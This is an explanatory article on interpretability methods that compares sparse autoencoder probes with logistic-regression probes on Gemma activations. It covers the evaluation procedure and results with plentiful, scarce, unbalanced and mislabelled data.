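# Sparse autoencoder probes compared with linear probes on raw activations

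## Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and the reason to combine them

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is spam, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. The probe can use those numbers directly, or a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), can first convert them into a much longer list of mostly inactive units, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Researchers had good reason to hope that probes would classify better with these units, especially when labelled examples are few or unreliable. Most tests have not supported that hope. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent advantage across 113 datasets.

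### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, an activation holds 2,304 numbers. Few of these numbers have a recognisable meaning on their own, but together they carry the information that later layers use to predict the next token, which may include the text's language, topic or tone.

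A linear probe turns an activation x into a probability p. It multiplies each number in x by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant c and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · x + c), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

This is ordinary logistic regression. To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on texts with known labels, stores the activations, and adjusts w and c until p is high for the positive texts and low for the others. The model itself does not change. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and noted that the fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a text's activations lie along it.

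Researchers first used probes to find out what a network represents and where. Alain and Bengio likened them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the input to 31% after the last block. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the image itself, so they attributed the fall to the information becoming easier to use. In their example, the raw bytes of a photograph of a lion hold at least as much information as the displayed picture, but a person can see the lion only in the picture. A linear probe measures this ease of use by testing whether a weighted sum of a layer's activations is enough to read off the property.

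*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stressed that a successful probe shows a correlation between the activations and the property, but does not show whether the model uses the property in its own predictions. A flexible probe may also memorise its training set. One check is to train the same probe on randomised labels and see how much worse it does. Linear probes tend to do much worse, as they should, while non-linear ones often do not, which is one argument for keeping probes simple.

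The second use is monitoring. A company can catch dangerous requests by having another language model examine every conversation, but this may double its computing bill. A probe adds almost no computation, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. However, the simple probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) were trained only on synthetic data and still reached a mean AUC above 0.91 on varied real-world datasets.

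AUC, the usual score in this literature, is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three spam messages the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two ordinary messages 0.6 and 0.2. The spam message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one spam and one ordinary message (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is useful for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales, but it doesn't help in choosing the threshold above which a monitor should raise an alarm.

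### Sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is trained on labeled examples to find one direction, for a property the researcher has already chosen. An SAE is meant to find all the meaningful directions at once, without labels.

The motivation for sparse autoencoders comes from neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time, because they then interfere little with each other. If this is right, an activation is approximately a sum of a few directions from a very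 large set, and it should be possible to recover that set.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation x into a longer vector z, whose entries are the latents. The decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the activation from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec z + b′

Each column of the matrix W_dec is one latent's direction, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its latent's strength. The function f keeps most latents at zero, and there are three common choices for it. For example, suppose four latents have the values −1.0, 0.2, 0.9 and 3.0 before f is applied.

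- ReLU sets negative values to zero, leaving 0.2, 0.9 and 3.0.
- TopK keeps only the K largest values; with K = 1, only 3.0 survives.
- JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold that training sets for each latent; with a threshold of 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0 survive unchanged.

Training minimises the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity among the latents. For ReLU SAEs, S is usually the sum of the latents' values (the L1 penalty). *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that this penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active, which harms the reconstruction. The paper's JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active latents instead. TopK SAEs need no penalty because K fixes that number in advance.

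An SAE's width is its total number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active on one token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a width of 73,728, which is 32 latents for every number in the activation, and an L0 between 80 and 320. Fewer than one latent in two hundred is therefore active on a typical token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a much wider SAE on GPT-4, with 16 million latents. Some latents stop activating during training, so width can overstate how many latents are in use. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

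For a fixed width and training method, a lower L0 generally means a worse reconstruction. Some of the activation is always lost.

### The argument for SAE probes

An SAE probe is a linear classifier whose inputs are latents, usually a small selection of them. The encoder computes the latents z from the raw activations x alone, so z cannot contain any information about the label that x lacks, and in practice it contains less. Any advantage of SAE probes must therefore come from presenting the remaining information in a form that is easier for a linear classifier to use. This argument rests on three premises, and a different prediction follows from each.

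If models represent concepts sparsely, as directions, linear probes on raw activations should already work well, and an SAE should be able to rebuild activations accurately from a few latents. Linear probes do work well, but the evidence on reconstruction is less clear. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of increasingly large SAEs, the fit improved substantially once they allowed for some error that never goes away. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, possibly including noise. Sparse directions therefore probably account for much of an activation but not all of it.

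**The latents match those concepts.** If this holds, many concepts should each have a single latent that classifies them well. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The latent missed some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired, so one human concept may be spread over several latents. Gao and colleagues ran a broader test on 61 classification tasks, recording the best result any single latent achieved on each. Single latents did better than single entries of the raw activation, but this is a weak baseline because a linear probe combines all the entries.

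**A classifier restricted to a few concept-like inputs should overfit less.** Overfitting means learning accidental patterns in the training examples that do not hold elsewhere. A linear classifier with 2,304 inputs can fit any labels on up to 2,305 texts, barring coincidences among their activations, while one with 16 inputs can do so on at most 17. The restricted classifier is therefore less able to memorise wrong labels, and if its inputs are concepts, it should also rely less on quirks of the training texts. Researchers call such a built-in preference for some solutions an inductive bias.

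The arithmetic somewhat overstates the SAE probe's advantage. A standard probe on raw activations is trained with a penalty on large weights, which also limits memorising. The SAE probe's 16 latents must also be chosen from tens of thousands, normally using the same labels. With ten training texts, a few irrelevant latents will separate the two classes by luck.

Still, the third premise yields the most specific prediction. With plentiful, clean data, the SAE probe should do slightly worse than the linear probe, because the SAE has discarded information and the bias helps little. As examples become scarcer, labels noisier or test texts less like the training texts, the SAE probe should match the linear probe and then outperform it. Kantamneni and Engels report in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they expected this pattern.

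Some people doubt that a failure of this prediction would count against SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had tested SAEs by using them to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training data. In a discussion of that work, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect decomposition into human-understandable latents might not produce probes that generalise much better. On this view, the experiments test the third premise, which is a claim about classifiers in general, and provide little evidence about the quality of the latents. Another commenter added that a model's own concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one behind the labels, in which case a latent that faithfully captured the model's concept would be the wrong input for the task. The DeepMind side replied that if SAEs are to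 be justified by their usefulness, they should help on tasks people care about, and that performing clearly worse than linear probes suggests they have failed to find the right concepts.

Marks seems right that the failed prediction does not show which premise is false, since the prediction depends on all three. But anyone deciding whether to use an SAE probe also needs all three to be true.

### Why classification became a test of SAEs

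It would be better to check the latents directly against the concepts a model uses, but nobody has a list of those concepts. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to determine whether an SAE was working and found none that was satisfactory. The difficulty persists in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), which compares latents with known factors only in synthetic data and uses reconstruction, label detection and steering for real models.

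Reconstruction error became the usual stand-in because it is easy to measure and improve. Gao and colleagues cautioned against relying on it, because an infinitely wide SAE could assign one latent to every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, without revealing any structure.

Korznikov and colleagues showed that the problem also arises at ordinary sizes. They built artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE whose width and L0 matched these values. When some directions were much more common than others, as is realistic, all four types captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. If real SAEs behave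 similarly, the latents they lack are those for rare concepts. These concepts often have few labelled examples, which is the situation where SAE probes were supposed to help. Randomly drawn directions are only a rough model of a language model's concepts, so the percentages should not be applied to real SAEs.

Classification avoids some of these difficulties. The labels are known, held-out examples show whether a probe generalises, and a probe on raw activations is a strong baseline that takes little compute. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues listed better classifiers among the theorised uses of SAE latents, at a time when many of the theorised benefits had yet to appear. Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing because people already use it and there was a plausible reason for SAEs to improve it.

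A good SAE probe score is weak evidence on its own. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while keeping some of their parts at or near their random starting values. On a benchmark of probes that use only a few latents, these partly random SAEs scored 0.69, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. Similarly, Alain and Bengio found in 2016 that passing data through the random layers of an untrained digit recogniser cut their probes' error from 8% to 2%. Spreading data out into many new dimensions can help a linear classifier even if none of the dimensions corresponds to a concept. The informative figure is therefore the difference between the scores of an SAE probe and a well-built probe on the raw activations of the same texts.

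## How the two kinds of probe are built and compared

The performance gap between an SAE probe and a probe on raw activations depends partly on choices that have little to do with SAEs, such as how many settings a researcher tries for each classifier and how they select the best one. Kantamneni and colleagues used the same procedure for all 113 of their datasets, and later studies have reused much of it. Each dataset consists of texts with yes-or-no labels, which range from easy to predict, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page.

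### From a text to a prediction

For both kinds of probe, the researcher runs the model on every text and saves the last token's activation at one layer. In these models a token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Pooling over all the tokens instead changes some results. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B, which is a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B and has activations of 3,584 numbers. Kantamneni and colleagues took the activations from layer 20, where the raw-activation probes worked best.

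The raw-activation recipe then has one step left: fit a logistic regression to the 3,584 numbers, with an L2 penalty on the weights. The SAE recipe has four steps left:

1. Encode each activation with an SAE that someone has already trained on that layer. The main experiments used Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of JumpReLU SAEs, in widths of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million.
2. Score every latent by how much its average value differs between the positive and the negative training texts.
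3. Keep the k latents with the highest scores and discard the rest. In most experiments k was 16 or 128.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those k latents, with an L1 penalty on the weights.

To write the score in step 2 as a formula, let z_ji be the value of latent i on text j, and let T₁ and T₀ be the sets of n₁ positive and n₀ negative training texts. The score of latent i is the absolute difference between its two class means:

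d_i = | (1/n₁) Σ_{j in T₁} z_ji − (1/n₀) Σ_{j in T₀} z_ji |

The formula takes the absolute value because a latent that is active mainly on negative texts can be as useful as one active mainly on positive texts. The regression gives the first kind of latent a negative weight.

A finished SAE probe takes little compute to run. The encoder of an SAE with 131,000 latents has about 470 million weights, but a JumpReLU SAE computes each latent independently, so a monitor needs only the encoder rows for the k selected latents. With k = 16, that is about 57,000 weights. The probe is then equivalent to 16 fixed linear probes, each of which outputs zero below some threshold, plus a small classifier that combines their outputs. The 16 directions come from the SAE's training, which uses no labels, so the labels determine only which directions the probe uses and how much weight each one gets.

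### Choosing latents by mean difference

The ranking step is older than SAE probes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used mean difference to pick individual neurons for small classifiers. It also tried other scores, such as mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label. These scores rate each neuron separately, so the top k may include several near-duplicates. The paper therefore also included an exact method that searches for the best set of k neurons jointly, but this requires a lot of computation with tens of thousands of latents.

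Mean difference needs only two averages per latent. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for comparing SAEs, uses it with k = 1, 2 and 5 latents. The analysis concentrates on k = 1 because the aim is to check whether an SAE isolates a given concept, and a classifier with 16 or 128 latents can succeed even if the SAE has split the concept across many latents.

The weakness of mean difference is that latents are on different scales. In the following invented example, a researcher has four spam messages, four ordinary messages and an SAE with four latents to build a spam detector. The last column gives the AUC of a probe that uses each latent alone.

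| Latent, and what it responds to | Values on spam | Values on ordinary messages | Class means | Mean difference | Difference in standard deviations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, numbers | 30, 50, 38, 46 | 28, 44, 40, 32 | 41 and 36 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| B, prize offers | 2, 3, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 1.51 | 0.88 |
| C, personal greetings | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 3, 0 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
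| D, commas | 11, 13, 12, 12 | 12, 12, 13, 11 | 12 and 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Latent A ranks above latent B, even though B is active only on spam. A's values are so large that a modest relative difference between its class means, 41 against 36, is bigger than B's mean on spam. With k = 1, the probe would use A and reach an AUC of 0.69 on these messages, although B would have given 0.88. Latent D has larger values than B but ranks last because its two class means are equal.

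One remedy is to divide each latent's values by their standard deviation before ranking. The latents then rank B, C, A, D, the same order as their AUCs. The F-statistic, another score in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, divides the variation between the classes by the variation within them. It gives the same order, with 8 for B, 2 for C and 0.76 for A.

The harm from plain ranking should shrink as k grows. With k = 2, the probe in the example includes B, and the regression can give A a small weight. The available evidence fits this. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) acknowledge that plain ranking may favour latents that activate strongly but discriminate poorly. They report that Kantamneni and colleagues found normalised ranking better for k below 32 and plain ranking sufficient for larger k. If so, plain ranking probably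 weakens probes with 16 latents somewhat and probes with 128 latents very little. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept plain ranking for their own SAE probes, which used 1,024 latents.

However, normalising can rank latents too highly when they are active on only a few texts. Suppose the SAE had a fifth latent with the value 0.1 on one spam message and zero on the other seven messages. Its mean difference would be only 0.025, but that is 0.76 standard deviations, which is more than for latent A. A wide SAE can have many latents that happen to be active on just one or two training texts, and normalising moves all of them up the ranking, so it makes sense to remove them first. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), which looks for latents that differ between two classes of text, filters out noisy latents before it standardises the rest and ranks them by mean difference.

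### L1 and L2 penalties

A logistic regression that separates its training classes perfectly can lower its training loss forever by making its weights larger. A penalty on the weights prevents this. Up to constant factors, both recipes minimise

Σ_j −log(probability given to the correct label of text j) + (1/C) · R(w)

where R(w) is the sum of the squared weights for the L2 penalty and the sum of their absolute values for the L1 penalty. The constant C sets the balance: a small C means a strong penalty.

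The L1 and L2 penalties favour different solutions. A probe that puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 inputs has the same L2 penalty, 1, as a probe that puts a weight of 1 on a single input, because L2 depends only on the length of the weight vector. The L1 penalty is 10 for the first probe and 1 for the second. L2 therefore suits raw activations, where the direction of a concept usually has small components along many inputs, while L1 suits latents if a few of them match the concept.

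L1 also sets some weights to exactly zero. The L2 penalty flattens out near zero, so shrinking a small weight to zero barely reduces the penalty. The L1 penalty falls at a constant rate, so a latent keeps a non-zero weight only if that weight improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. An SAE probe therefore uses at most k latents, and a probe with k = 128 may use far fewer.

This pairing of penalties and inputs is optional. Kantamneni and colleagues used L2 for the SAE probes as well in their first experiments. Tyagi and Heimersheim used the later pairing because they hypothesized that only a few latents are relevant to any one concept.

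The weights of an L1 probe don't reliably show which latents matter most. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* notes that the penalty biases the weights and that they change with the number of latents in the regression. The paper instead fits several regressions and orders the latents by their median rank across them.

### The baselines and their tuning

As baselines, Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations:

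- Logistic regression, with C between 0.00001 and 100,000.
- PCA regression, which first finds the directions along which the training activations vary most (the principal components) and then fits a logistic regression to the activations' positions along the top few. The number of directions ranged from 1 to 100, or to the number of training texts if that was smaller.
- Nearest neighbours, which scores a new text by the labels of the training texts with the closest activations. The number of neighbours also went up to 100.
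- XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers varied the number of trees from 50 to 250 and their depth from 2 to 5, along with several other settings.
- A multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network, here with one to three hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units.

Only the first two are linear in the activations, so the comparison also includes some non-linear classifiers. PCA regression is an especially useful baseline because, like an SAE probe, it gives the classifier a small number of inputs computed without labels. If having few inputs were enough to prevent overfitting, PCA regression should benefit as much as an SAE probe. If the SAE probe still did better, that would suggest that the latents themselves were helping.

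Each method got ten hyperparameter settings. That is plenty for logistic regression, which has only one hyperparameter to tune, but it covers less than 5% of the multilayer perceptron's 225 combinations of depth, width, learning rate and weight penalty. This may partly explain why logistic regression was most often the best baseline, and it suggests that more tuning could only have strengthened the non-linear baselines. The SAE probes used one type of classifier but drew on SAEs of several widths and on two values of k.

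The researchers chose among the settings by validation AUC, and the way they measured it depended on the number of labelled texts:

| Labelled texts | How the researchers chose a setting |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | Train on all the texts and take the highest AUC on those same texts |
| 4–12 | Hold out two texts at a time, train on the rest, and average over the splits |
| 13–128 | Divide the texts into six parts and hold out each part in turn |
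| More than 128 | Train on 80% of the texts and validate on the other 20% |

With two or three texts, this procedure gives almost no guidance, because nearly every classifier ranks its own training texts perfectly. With 4 to 12 texts, a held-out pair with one text of each class can give an AUC of only 0, 0.5 or 1, so only the average over many pairs is informative. Even for the largest training sets, a fifth of the 1,024 texts is about 205, and an AUC of 0.90 measured on that many texts has a standard error of about 0.02. Good probes often differ by less than that. Two probes scored on the same texts share part of this error, so the difference between them is somewhat more precise than either score, but chance still affects which probe is chosen.

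Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation data in their main experiments. They were interested in monitors for rare misbehaviour, where a developer may have thousands of harmless examples but only one to ten harmful ones, and needs all the harmful ones for training. They therefore fixed C at 1 for both kinds of probe, although the same value may not suit 1,024 latents and thousands of raw activation values equally well.

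### The quiver-of-arrows test

In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues recount that they first compared SAE probes with baselines by taking the best test score from each group. SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. When they instead picked the method by validation AUC, they could not reliably identify the better of the SAE probe and the baseline, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance.

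They then adopted a test that asks how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. They call it the quiver of arrows, with each method as an arrow. Let P be the set of baseline methods. For each method p, let V(p) be its validation AUC at its best setting, and let T(p) be its test AUC at that setting. The researcher picks the method with the highest validation AUC,

p* = the p in P with the largest V(p),

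and records T(p*). The researcher then adds the SAE probes to form a larger set P′, picks its best method q* in the same way, and computes the gain

Δ = T(q*) − T(p*).

A positive Δ means that having the SAE probes available improved the final result. The researchers average Δ over many datasets.

The following invented scores show how an SAE probe can win on validation and lose on test.

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
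|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| PCA regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| SAE probe, k = 16 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| SAE probe, k = 128 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Logistic regression has the highest validation AUC among the baselines, so the first test score is its 0.90. When the SAE probes are added, the one with 128 latents has the highest validation AUC, but its test AUC is only 0.88. Δ is therefore −0.02, so adding SAE probes made the practitioner's result worse. The practitioner has no test labels and can't choose probes by test AUC. Comparing the best test AUCs would have favored the SAE probes, with 0.92 for the one with 16 latents against 0.91 for the multilayer perceptron, even though that SAE probe had a lower validation AUC than logistic regression.

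An average Δ near zero can mean that the SAE probes were never chosen, since Δ is exactly zero on any dataset where a baseline still wins on validation. It can also mean that they were chosen but only matched the baselines, or that their gains on some datasets cancelled their losses on others. Knowing how often the procedure selects an SAE probe helps distinguish these cases.

With very few training texts, most methods reach a perfect validation AUC, so the choice of probe depends on how ties are broken. Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes, taking the narrowest SAE first and then the largest k. The procedure therefore mostly selected SAE probes when data were scarce, which makes the test in that setting close to a direct comparison between an SAE probe and a baseline. Breaking ties the other way would often have selected a baseline and made Δ zero, and the experiment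 would have provided little evidence about the setting where SAE probes seemed most promising.

### Is the comparison fair to SAE probes?

Adding several SAE probes at once can put them at a disadvantage, because a winner chosen from more candidates is more likely to have overfitted. Suppose every SAE probe is slightly worse than the best baseline but has a 20% chance of beating it on the validation data by luck. Adding one SAE probe then gives a 20% chance of a wrong choice. Adding six, as three widths and two values of k would allow, raises that chance to 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, if their luck is independent. The real figure would be lower, because probes trained on the same texts tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

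Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage and give two replies. One is that the test is the right one for a practitioner, who would face the same risk after adding SAE probes to their methods. The other is that the selection step does not explain the negative results. When they compared the test AUC of the best SAE probe directly with that of the best baseline, the SAE probes still did worse. The second reply is more convincing, because a practitioner could reduce the risk described in the first by adding only one well-chosen SAE probe.

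They also admit a small leak of test data. They looked at test AUCs on the ordinary versions of the datasets to choose k and the SAEs for the later experiments. They defend this by saying that they relied on trends across many datasets, much as they might to give future users rules of thumb. The leak should help the SAE probes, so it cannot explain why those probes failed to beat the baselines.

The choice of layer is harder to defend, because it favoured the baselines. In the discussion under *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, one commenter argued that even an ideal SAE, with perfect reconstruction and a clear latent for every concept the model represents, might lose this comparison. The model might represent the relevant concept at another layer, or nowhere as a single direction, or a complex label might depend on more than k concepts. In each case, a raw-activation probe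 could still combine thousands of weakly related numbers, or use a non-linear method to build something more useful, while a probe with few latents could not. The commenter proposed including every method at a range of layers in the quiver. A reply said this would probably not make a big difference, but that using one layer does favour the raw-activation probes somewhat.

The objection about k is weaker than the one about layers. The limit on k is part of the SAE recipe, and anyone who finds it too tight can raise it, though this gives up some of the protection against overfitting that motivated the limit. The objection about layers identifies a real gap in the experiment, but the gap mainly affects what the results imply about the quality of SAEs. The comparison is still fair for someone who already stores activations from layer 20 and wants to know which probe to train on them.

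The software package *sae probes* contains the original study's code in reusable form, so other researchers can check how much the layer matters. Users can choose the model, layer, SAE, penalty and values of k, and run the baselines on the same activations. The package covers settings with plentiful, scarce and unbalanced data.

The package also serves as a benchmark for ranking SAEs, which is a different task from deciding whether to use an SAE probe at all. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true concepts are known. On tasks that each concerned one concept within the SAEs' coverage, nearly every SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99 when the probe used 16 latents (k = 16). But the SAEs' scores for how closely their latents matched the true concepts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. A classifier that combines 16 latents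 can apparently recover a concept that no single latent captures cleanly. High accuracy at k = 16 therefore does little to distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones, even when it fairly measures what a probe can do.

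## Results with plentiful, scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

With plentiful, clean labels, SAE probes on Gemma-2-9B did slightly worse than probes on raw activations, as Kantamneni and colleagues had expected. They had also expected SAE probes to outperform raw-activation probes when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong, but found no such advantage. Several other 2025 studies report an advantage for SAE probes, but each differs from this comparison in ways that may explain it.

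### The datasets and the choice of SAEs

Some of the 113 datasets concern facts about a person or place named in the text, such as whether a historical figure was a politician, which sport an athlete played or whether a location in New York is in Manhattan. Others concern the text itself: whether it is spam, whether a piece of code is Python, whether a tweet expresses happiness, or whether ChatGPT wrote it. The hardest involve judgement or reasoning, such as whether a statement about everyday life is true or whether one sentence follows from another. The texts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens. Test sets contain 1,945 texts on average and at least 100, so test scores are usually much more precise than the validation scores used to choose between methods.

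Gemma Scope offers many SAEs for layer 20, so to choose among them the researchers trained probes on all of them, with up to 1,024 training texts per dataset and a range of values for k. Width hardly affected performance. A higher L0 and a larger k both improved it, and on almost every dataset the AUC rose as k grew from 1 to 512. For the main experiments they therefore used the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths. They set k to 128 for performance and to 16 because a probe with so few latents is easy to interpret and might overfit less.

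These preliminary results already raised doubts about the case for SAE probes. At least with plentiful data, SAE probes improved with a higher L0, which makes the SAE's output less sparse, and with a larger k, which makes the probe less selective. Both changes make an SAE probe more like a probe on raw activations.

### Plentiful, balanced data

In the standard condition, the probes had up to 1,024 training texts with balanced classes. The researchers applied the quiver-of-arrows test, which uses validation scores to select a method for each dataset. When SAE probes were added to the baselines, they were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The whole decrease came from those 14 datasets, because the selected method did not change on the other 99. On the 14, the SAE probes scored at least as well as the baselines on validation data but worse on average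 on test data.

The study also lists individual scores for 46 datasets. Logistic regression on raw activations had a higher test AUC than an SAE probe with 128 latents on 36 of them and a lower one on a single dataset. The two were equal to three decimal places on the other nine. On average, the SAE probe's AUC was 0.015 lower, and with a sparser SAE, whose L0 was 68 instead of 408, it was 0.026 lower.

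| What the probe predicts | Raw activations | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains "living room" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A message is spam | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| A historical figure was a politician | 0.750 | 0.746 |
| An answer about everyday physics is right | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| The answer to an arithmetic question is right | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| A text is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 |
| Two sentences have the same meaning | 0.891 | 0.823 |
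| A common-sense statement is true | 0.695 | 0.708 |

The gap between the two probes disappears when a single phrase determines the label, because some latent usually responds to that phrase. The gap is largest on the task of comparing two sentences, where the label depends on how the sentences relate rather than on their topics. An SAE may have no small set of latents for such a relation, while a linear probe can still combine thousands of activation values into a direction for it. The SAE probe does better on only one task, by a small margin, and both probes perform poorly there.

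It is unclear from these results whether the SAEs or the labels are at fault, because a language model may not represent "hate speech" quite as the people who labelled the data understood it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic activations whose underlying concepts are known exactly. Linear probes trained on activations from a pool of 2 million detected the 4,096 most common concepts with a mean F1 of 0.974. (F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the positives and raises few false alarms; its maximum is 1.) The best SAE reached about 0.88. Because the labels match the concepts by construction, the SAEs must have captured some concepts imperfectly. However, the probes had far more labelled data than most practitioners could collect.

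Better SAEs might close the gap, but progress up to the end of 2024 was slow. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs in all the regimes on Gemma-2-2B, ranging from the ReLU SAEs of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAEs of December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was small compared with the scatter and not statistically significant. Developers still test new designs on the datasets, for example in *Shaped SAEs* (2026).

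### Scarce data

To test the effect of scarce data, the researchers trained probes on training sets of 20 sizes, from 2 to 1,024 texts, and tested them on the usual test sets. Adding SAE probes to the available methods brought no meaningful improvement at any size. When the researchers skipped the selection step and averaged test scores directly, SAE probes again did worse than logistic regression.

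At the smallest training sizes, the selection procedure often chose an SAE probe, mainly because many methods tied and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. Suppose there are four training texts, two of each class, and two are held out for validation. An AUC needs both classes, and only four of the six possible held-out pairs contain one text from each. Unless the two texts receive equal scores, each of these four pairs gives an AUC of 0 or 1, so a method's average can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The procedure chooses among five baselines and six SAE probes, and on an easy dataset several of them will tie at 1.

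How often the procedure chose an SAE probe is therefore poor evidence in this regime. The relevant measure is the test score after the choice, which did not improve on average.

One likely reason for the lack of benefit is that so few texts are a poor guide to which latents to select. If the only two positive texts both mention a city, a latent for cities can outrank the latent for the property of interest. The regression cannot correct this if the right latent was not selected. Raising k makes the right latent more likely to be included, but it also gives the regression more irrelevant inputs.

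### Unbalanced classes

In many applications one class is much rarer than the other. The researchers varied the share of positive training texts from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points, and used the same share in the test set. SAE probes again brought no average improvement at any setting.

The procedure chose SAE probes more often when the imbalance was extreme, probably for a reason similar to the one behind the ties with small training sets. If 5% of 1,000 training texts are positive, there are 50 positive texts, and holding out a fifth of the data for validation leaves about 10 of them in the validation set. The validation AUC then depends heavily on how a method ranks those 10 texts, and testing six SAE probes gives six chances for one to score well by luck.

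The experiment covers only class imbalance that is the same in training and in use. It does not test what happens when a developer trains a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, then applies it to traffic in which harm is rare. AUC would capture little of the effect of this change, because it does not depend on how common each class is.

### Mislabelled data

To imitate careless labelling, the researchers flipped some of the training labels at random and kept the test labels correct. The share flipped rose in steps of five percentage points from 0% to 50%, at which point the training labels carry no information.

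The quiver-of-arrows test breaks down here, because the validation labels are as unreliable as the training labels. A short calculation shows how badly. Suppose the classes are balanced, a fraction f of the labels is flipped at random, and a probe has a true AUC of A. Take one text labelled positive and one labelled negative:

- With probability (1 − f)², both labels are right, and the probe ranks the pair in the order of the labels with probability A.
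- With probability f², both labels are wrong, and the probe agrees with them with probability 1 − A.
- With probability 2f(1 − f), exactly one label is wrong. Both texts then belong to the same class, and the probe agrees with the labels half the time.

Adding these up gives the AUC that the probe will show, on average, on the flipped labels:

observed AUC = f + (1 − 2f)A

With 30% of the labels flipped, a probe with a true AUC of 0.95 scores about 0.68 and one with 0.90 scores about 0.66. The better probe is still ahead on average, but by 0.02 instead of 0.05. With about 205 validation texts, the standard error of each score is about 0.04, so chance often decides which probe comes first. With 50% of the labels flipped, every probe has an expected score of 0.5.

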